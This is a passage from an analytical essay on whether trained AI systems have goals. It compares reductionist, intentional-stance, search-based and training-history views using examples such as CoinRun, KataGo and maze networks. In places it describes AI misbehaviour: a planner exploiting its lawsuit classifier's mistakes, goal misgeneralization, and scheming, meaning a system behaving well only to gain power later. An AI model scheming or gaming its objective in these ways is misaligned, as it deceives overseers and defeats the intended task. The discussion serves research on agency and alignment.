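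Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the philosophers on their side, and the two positions are close. The main difference is that someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance uses a goal description to predict what the system will do next, while Belrose and Pope would rather predict it from the patterns of behaviour in the training data. They admit that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

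One of Belrose and Pope's arguments is that a network with a slot for any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the goal it has, and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. Another draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point about natural selection. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small black dots would catch the same food, so natural selection can't prefer either. Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no precise fact about which of the two the frog is aiming at.

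Belrose and Pope use a hospital example to argue against the idea that search would give a system a goal. A language model generates N possible plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planning system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches and has an explicit objective, but they deny that its behaviour must amount to minimizing lawsuits. With a very large N, it would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room continually and never operate.

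This is a strong argument against assuming that an internal objective means what its designers call it. It is a weaker argument against the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because the system does minimize the objective it represents, which is the classifier's estimate. The chess network that played aimlessly in won positions is a real example of the same kind, because its estimates did not quite match the task of finishing the game.

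### Replies to the reductionists

Commenters under the essay disputed several of these steps. One pointed out that a reductionist can reduce goals to mechanisms inside a system rather than to behaviour. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this objection in a footnote. They argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, and that this kind of dependence usually indicates that behaviour is more basic than goals. I don't think it shows that here. Changing the destination in the planner's memory would also change its behaviour in some situation, but the stored destination still explains the turns it takes.

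The same commenter doubted that training a network as a whole prevents it from developing separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they have organs. The commenter added that psychology had good reasons to abandon behaviourism. One of the essay's authors replied that behaviourism is more plausible for AI, because reinforcement learning's equations directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. But the equations describe which actions training rewards, and the network may compute those actions in many ways. The Sokoban agent, for example, was trained this way and developed a mechanism for building routes and choosing between them.

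Another commenter said that we could describe a chess program with a giant table of what it does in each position, or by saying that it is trying to win. The second description is far shorter and predicts the program's moves nearly as well. A reductionist can accept this, but then the summary has real content, because most possible tables of chess moves have no short description. A third commenter noted that people do seem to have internal goals, and that some change in a person's brain could make that person coherently pursue different ones. Anyone who argues that artificial systems lack goals should therefore explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

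Several commenters also questioned the counting itself, saying that a sound version would weight the possible goals by simplicity instead of treating them all as equally likely. Another pointed out that moving the coin in a small number of training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, although countless strange policies would have fitted the same levels.

### Clean and messy goals

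Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticizes, doesn't assume that models will have a goal slot. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, he distinguishes two ways a system could be goal-directed. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the world model and the reasoning that serve it, so changing the goal redirects everything else. In a messy system, the direction comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that local circumstances activate, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and skills.

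Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphexish", which means behaving in a way that looks purposeful but depends on brittle rules. The word comes from the Sphex wasp, known for repeating a routine when someone disturbs it. People are somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do a task we have never done, but we also grab a cookie without deciding to as we walk past the jar. A bond trader's rules of thumb may beat careful reasoning about each trade and then fail completely in another market. Pressure to adapt to new obstacles favours explicit reasoning over rules of thumb, which are favoured when there is pressure to be fast in a familiar setting.

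When an agent's values and abilities are not separate, changing what it wants can also change how well it works. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal rights advocate who plans to give the wages to charity. The advocate will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because the compassion behind the plan also makes the work harder to do.

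The redirected maze network looks messy in this sense, because it followed its new target well only near its usual routes. Even KataGo isn't completely clean. Its programmers could replace the rule for who wins, but its network's value estimates would still reflect the old rule and mislead the search until someone retrained the network.

Messy goals can still be dangerous, as humans show, but Carlsmith suspects that scheming requires cleaner goals than most tasks do. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power later, and it has to be ready to stop when that calculation changes. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts flexibly to win but is brittle in other ways, and its flexibility would not be enough for scheming.

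### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

If goals come in degrees, a measurement might help. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a decision is goal-directed towards some utility function to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it optimizes that function. For a mouse that turns towards the cheese at a two-way junction with probability p of at least one half, this comes to

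$$1-H(p)\ \text{bits}$$

which is how much better the assumption predicts than a coin toss. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1, one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.53, and one that turns at random scores 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score is objective. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. If the mouse reaches the cheese, the score doesn't show whether it wanted this piece or any piece, or whether it wanted to eat it now or keep it for later. When two mice watch each other, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

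Rajcic and Søgaard criticize attempts to find goals by training probes on a network's internals. Different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and part of what a goal is about may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may internally be tracking something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tested whether a probe could tell from the weights which task each had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

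This experiment supports only a narrow conclusion. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so a probe given raw weights may miss what a test of the network's activity would reveal. Sorting points into two classes is also not much like pursuing an outcome. Mini et al. and Beckmann et al. did find internal states they could change to send a network somewhere else, so researchers can sometimes access the states that guide a network towards a place.

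Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well somebody's model fits a system, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. The score does depend on a model, but it isn't arbitrary, because once two people agree on the possible goals and actions, there is a fact about which goal predicts the behaviour better.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves through grids towards a goal. It compares the model's moves with the best possible ones for different grid sizes, numbers of obstacles and arrangements of goals. Performance depended on how hard the task was, but held up when the researchers transformed a grid in ways that left it equally hard. The study also examines the model's internal representations, which matters because behaviour of this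 kind would fit any of the four positions.

### Tests that could divide the positions

The table applies the first three standards to systems from this section and earlier ones. Goal reductionists can accept the last column, but they deny that there is any further fact about which systems have goals.

| System | Searches, scored by a represented objective | Represented end | Reliable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
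| Table robot | No | No | Yes |
| Wall-follower | No | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maze network with a movable target | Not tested | Yes | Partly, since it sometimes went to the corner and not the cheese |
| Sokoban agent | Searches, but no score for whole plans found | Probably, though the edits changed its routes and not its targets | Yes |
| KataGo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some experiments could still change people's minds, because each position implies something about how trained systems work. One is to change the goal a network represents to something that training never rewarded. If goals are fully separate from skills, the network should use all its skills to pursue the new goal. If Belrose and Pope are right that full separation is too inefficient to expect, the change should work only where training made separation useful. The maze network's weak response far from its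 usual routes fits their expectation better. A network trained on thousands of destinations would be a poor test subject, since everyone expects it to be able to navigate to another one.

A second experiment would compare two agents that do equally well in ordinary mazes, one with a known internal search and one without. The researchers would close familiar connections, tell both agents about the change, and record where each went. If only the searching agent kept heading for the same destination, that would support the assumption that Hubinger and colleagues make about search and coherent objectives. If both did, there would be less reason to treat search as necessary for a real goal. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that separates the effect of search from the effects of other differences between agents in this way.

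Another useful test would be to give a searching system more computing time and see whether it gets closer to its apparent aim or only scores higher. Existing results are mixed. More search made KataGo harder to beat, even with a flawed network. In the simplified Pac-Man mazes, a very large search lowered performance even though the simulator was exact, as one would expect from the hospital example if the stored values were misleading. Whether more search helps seems to depend on how well the scoring works outside the situations it was learned from.

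Other tests can't distinguish between the four positions. Testing a robot on more layouts with the same 40 passages would show how general its skill is, but all four positions allow for a robot that succeeds in every layout. A devaluation test separates systems that use an outcome's current value from those that don't, but a reductionist can describe the result as another pattern of behaviour. Dennett and the reductionists could agree on every observation of a system's behaviour and internal workings, and disagree only about whether "it has a goal" states a fact.

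The planner and the table robot are the extreme case. If the table's author copied every entry from the planner, the two robots would make the same turn in every layout. Opening them up would show everyone how they differ. Someone who thinks a goal requires search would say that the table robot never had one, while Dennett could say that it had one as much as the planner did. Both would still make the same prediction about its turn at the next fork.

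## Whether a trained policy's goal lies in the process that trained it

The table robot turns the right way because someone copied its table entries from a planner that compared routes. If anything aimed at the exit, it seems to have been the planner, not the table. The same could be true of a policy network whose weights no longer change. During training, the network tried many behaviours, and training strengthened those that led to reward. On this view, the aiming happened during training, and the frozen network only carries out what training selected.

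People who look to training for the goal disagree about whether the frozen network has one. Some conclude that it has none, while others think that it has one and that its training history determines what the goal is.

### Taste buds and lookup tables

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the comparison with evolution in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they still steer people towards both now that many people eat too much. Someone who was trying to spread their genes would refuse a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky therefore agrees with the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. In a longer passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, Tooby and Cosmides add that natural selection can't "see" an individual in a specific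 situation and fit its behaviour to that situation. Training has the same limit. It fitted the weights to the levels it used, and it can't adjust them for a crate that appears after it has ended.

Yudkowsky also warns against confusing a tool with its designer's purpose. A toaster won't reshape itself to take a whole loaf, because the intention to make toast was only in the designer's mind. A screwdriver's cause, shape, consequences and meaning to a user are four different things, and only the shape is in the screwdriver. This supports the claim that a frozen network doesn't contain its trainers' aims, but the network could still have aims of its own. In Yudkowsky's example, people who want chocolate make plans to get it, although their ancestors had none and eating too much may even reduce the number of children they have.

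*GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, is about a giant lookup table that gives the same output as a human brain for every input, much like Block's conversation machine. Very few possible tables match a brain, so Yudkowsky asks where a matching one came from. If a programmer computed the table from a description of a brain, he compares a table that writes essays about consciousness to a phone that transmits someone else's voice. If a factory made every possible table and someone picked out the humanlike one, he attributes the consciousness to whoever picked it.

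Yudkowsky's argument is about consciousness, and applying it to goals is a natural but additional step. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two equally good tic-tac-toe players, much like the planner and the table robot. One searches for its moves and the other looks them up in a table, and only the first seems driven by a goal. If someone used the search to fill in the table, the second player's good moves also come from a search, one that finished before the game began.

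Tracing the moves back this way explains why the table is good, but it is hard to know where to stop. The planner got its destination from a programmer, and the programmer's ability to want things came from evolution, which has no aims. If being produced by a selection process meant that a system had no goals of its own, people wouldn't have any either. The thesis therefore needs a reason to treat training differently from the rest of a system's past.

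### Causes that trigger and causes that structure

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event that its effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. When the CoinRun agent jumps over a pit, the image of the pit triggers the jump, and training is the reason that this image leads to a jump.

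Learning is also central to Dretske's account of action, as Butlin (2022) explains it in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Suppose a bird tries eating red pellets and likes them. It has an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and it learns to peck when it is in that state. Pecking counts as an action because the bird learned it, and because the link between the state and the pellets helps explain why it did. A thermostat also has an internal state that produces an output, but its designers connected the two. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count here when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement but acknowledges that it needs more justification.

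Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, give selection by evolution a similar role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for. An advantage of this view is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. The theories could also help with Scheffler's cat, which crouches at a mousehole where no mouse appears. If cats crouch like this because doing so has caught them mice in the past, the behaviour is for catching mice even when it catches none.

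But a thing can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats a well-known counterexample, a leaking gas hose that stays broken because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Having a function is also not enough for having a goal. The image classifier AlexNet learned to label pictures of pandas through internal states that correlate with pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

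Butlin explains that AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next, and that training scored each answer separately. By contrast, a network that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning may have to make a move that brings no reward now in order to reach a position where it can get more later. According to Butlin, a system has a goal if it produces its outputs because of a learning process that is sensitive to how outputs affect what comes next and that promotes reward over a whole episode.

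This account sometimes gives different answers for systems that behave identically. An engineer could train a second network to copy the Atari player's moves by supervised learning, in which each training input comes with the correct output. Butlin would say that the copy has no goal, since nothing in its training depended on where the moves led. The small Atari networks that Rusu and colleagues made by distillation seem to be copies of this kind, and so does the chess network that learned from Stockfish's estimates. A planner whose programmer gives it a complete model isn't an agent for Butlin either, because it hasn't learned anything, but it does have a goal under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues.

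Butlin prefers to judge agency by what caused a system's outputs, so a trained system is still an agent after engineers freeze it and it stops learning. A frozen Atari player, for example, still makes a move because such moves led to points in training. If we instead required agents to be able to learn, the system would stop being one when it was frozen. Butlin adds that this sense of "goal" differs from the one in which a person has a goal in mind, and from the one psychologists use to contrast a rat's goal-directed behaviour with its habits. A system can therefore have a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail a devaluation test.

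### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about frozen policies. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

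$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 25% of the time. The two chances swap. A mouse that finds this out and starts choosing left has adapted to a change in what its actions do, so it counts as an agent.

The same method can identify what the mouse wants. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, this would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

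If someone swaps the left and right buttons in CoinRun, a frozen network that has learned to press "right" will keep pressing it and run left. If training continues, the network will eventually learn to press "left". Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the learned policy generally is not one. They treat a thermostat the same way. It doesn't adapt when a cooler replaces its heater, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

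The words "in general" matter because some systems can pass the test without any training. If a planner receives a corrected model in which the buttons have swapped places, it will choose the other button. Under the definition, the goal lies in training only when the finished system cannot respond to information about what its actions now do.

Even the claim that training aims at reward depends on how we divide up the process. Many systems, including the CoinRun agent, learn a critic alongside the policy, or actor. When Kenton and colleagues model the two separately, they get an actor whose objective is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and a critic whose objective is to predict the reward accurately. When they model them as one part, they get a single agent that tries to influence the reward. They acknowledge that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables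 the model includes.

### Duplicates, unintended ends and edited weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks as Davidson would. It hasn't learned anything, so on Butlin's account it isn't an agent at first. Butlin accepts this, and Davidson also denied that the replica would have thoughts. But if a fallen tree blocked the path, Swampman would get around it exactly as Davidson would have, and it is hard to believe that only one of them was trying to reach the house.

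The network version of the objection is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained policy. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, the chance of a match is one in 2^32,000,000. Discussing lookup tables, Yudkowsky replies that such a coincidence only happens because a philosopher specifies it, and that a table which really arose by chance probably wouldn't be conscious. The objection stands even though the match is improbable, because we need the file's numbers to predict what it will do in a maze, and knowing that nobody trained it wouldn't change the prediction.

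Alex Turner raises a different difficulty in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), about a common kind of model-free training. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may never have computed anything about the button, so it won't necessarily learn to seek the button.

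Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, as the wall accompanied the coin in CoinRun. Turner adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that aim to spread their genes. So we can't infer that a system aims at something just because a process selected it for achieving that thing.

De Font Reaulx describes a related tension in using reward to explain how people and animals act. Reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that drives learning and something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve, but one thing may not be able to fill both roles.

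Turner's argument is a serious problem for anyone who says that a policy's goal is whatever training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* notes that a system may pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one, which would be impossible if the specification settled the goal. A defender of the history view could call the CoinRun agent's behaviour a malfunction. This isn't absurd, since malfunctions can be quite efficient, as when an immune system attacks the body's own tissue. But calling the behaviour a malfunction doesn't help us predict that the agent will run to the wall.

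Changes made after training cause a similar problem. Mini and colleagues redirected their maze network by changing one activation, and an engineer could make such a change permanent by editing the network's weights or program. The network would then head somewhere else despite having the same training history. We could count the engineer's intentions as part of that history, but a faulty memory chip might change the same numbers by accident. The change might give the network a new end or only a false location for the old one, but in either case where it goes depends on its present state. Resumed training would tend to undo the change if the new destination earned less reward, so Kenton and colleagues could still say that the network and its training together aim at the old end.

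### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose we train two networks on CoinRun levels in which the coin always stands against the far wall. One network gets a reward when the agent touches the coin, and the other gets the same reward when the agent reaches the wall. The agent always does both on the same step, and the level then ends. If both runs use the same starting weights, levels and random numbers, every reward and every change to the weights will be the same, so the two networks will end up identical.

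| View | Network rewarded for the coin | Network rewarded for reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin: the goal comes from the network's history | Reward, which came from the coin | Reward, which came from the wall |
| Kenton and colleagues: an agent adapts to changed effects | Not an agent when frozen, but together with its training aims at the coin | Not an agent when frozen, but together with its training aims at the wall |
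| A goal is a represented end | Whatever its internal state stands for, if it has such a state | The same |
| A goal requires search scored by a represented objective | None, unless the network contains such a search | The same |
| A goal is a reliable pattern of behaviour | Probably moving right | The same |

If we now freeze both networks and move the coin to the middle of the level, all of these views have to predict that both will behave the same way, because the networks do the same arithmetic on the same picture. Koch and colleagues' results suggest that both would usually run past the coin. The history view adds only the judgement that the network rewarded for the coin has failed and the other has succeeded.

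*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals that fit an agent's training rewards the training-compatible goal set, and predicts that the agent will learn one of them. The two networks received the same rewards, so they have the same set, which includes both the coin and the wall. Belrose and Pope's frog, with its flies and small black dots, raised a similar problem. In our example, the reward program responded to a particular event, but which event it was made no difference to any of the weights.

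If training resumed with the coin still at the wall, the networks would remain identical. If the coin moved around, the network rewarded for collecting it would probably begin to do so, as Koch and colleagues' agents did. The network rewarded for reaching the wall already gets its reward, so further training should change it little. Kenton and colleagues' definition predicts this difference.

But suppose we swap the two reward programs before training resumes. The network that was previously rewarded for the coin now keeps running to the wall, and the other one learns to collect the coin. What each network does after further training depends only on its current weights and the rewards it gets from now on. Kenton and colleagues' prediction is therefore about a network together with a training process that is still available. If the engineers have deleted the training program, the prediction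 only describes what would happen if they wrote it again.

History is still useful evidence, because nobody can simply read a goal off a network's weights. If we learn that a network was rewarded for reaching coins in random places, we should expect it to go to coins, because such training tends to produce weights that lead to coins. We don't need that evidence in the example, where we already know that the weights are the same. History also explains why the network came to have a tendency to run right, which the weights alone can't explain. Dretske calls this kind of cause a structuring cause, and it doesn't require the goal to be in the past.

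### A frozen policy that goes on learning

An agent that learns in context can change what it does while its weights stay fixed, so the case against frozen policies may not apply to it. In a game with two levers, suppose one gives a reward on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%. If the left lever was always the better one in training, a network with no memory will learn to pull it and will keep pulling the left lever after someone swaps the two.

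Now suppose the levers swapped without warning during training, about once in 500 rounds, and the network received a record of its pulls and rewards. After a long run of wins on the left, two failures in a row raise the probability that the levers have swapped to only about 17%, but a third raises it to about 65%. A network that has learned to play well will therefore move to the right lever after the third failure, without any change to its weights.

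To test for such adaptation, Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse into the same grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier episodes, and looking at its choices once they have settled. We could do the same with a frozen in-context learner and reverse its controls in every episode. If it learns to press the opposite buttons and reaches the same place as before, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, and the frozen network counts as an agent. Whether a particular network could do this would depend on its training, as AdA's failure with tools suggests.

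The result also depends on whether we describe the network as one fixed policy or as a learner that produces new policies. We can get a clear answer from Kenton and colleagues' definition only after we decide whether to count the record in the network's memory as something the network observes or as part of what it has learned.

The transformer that Liang and Lai trained to reproduce SARSA's updates is a difficult case for Butlin's account. Its weights came from supervised learning, which Butlin thinks can't produce a goal. But SARSA gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, and Butlin counts such learning as enough for agency. When the frozen transformer enters a new world and learns from its own moves, it seems to acquire a goal through an internal process. If so, the relevant history is the experience in its context rather than the training that set its weights.

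The original training still affects what an in-context learner pursues. *Willpower, Human and Machine* compares early evolution, which built in fixed responses to light or to a red dot, with the later evolution of drives such as hunger. Evolution gave people hunger, and they learned for themselves to open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Similarly, training can give an in-context learner a tendency to repeat whatever earns reward, and the learner then finds out where the reward is in each world.

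We can repeat the test with two identical learners of this kind. We freeze their weights and put them in separate worlds, where we reward one for reaching coins and the other for reaching walls. Each receives its rewards as part of its input. If they learn well, one will start going to coins and the other to walls, although their weights are still the same. Their recent histories now affect their behaviour through the records left in memory. If we copied the first learner's memory into the second, the second would go to coins too, even though it had never been rewarded for reaching one.
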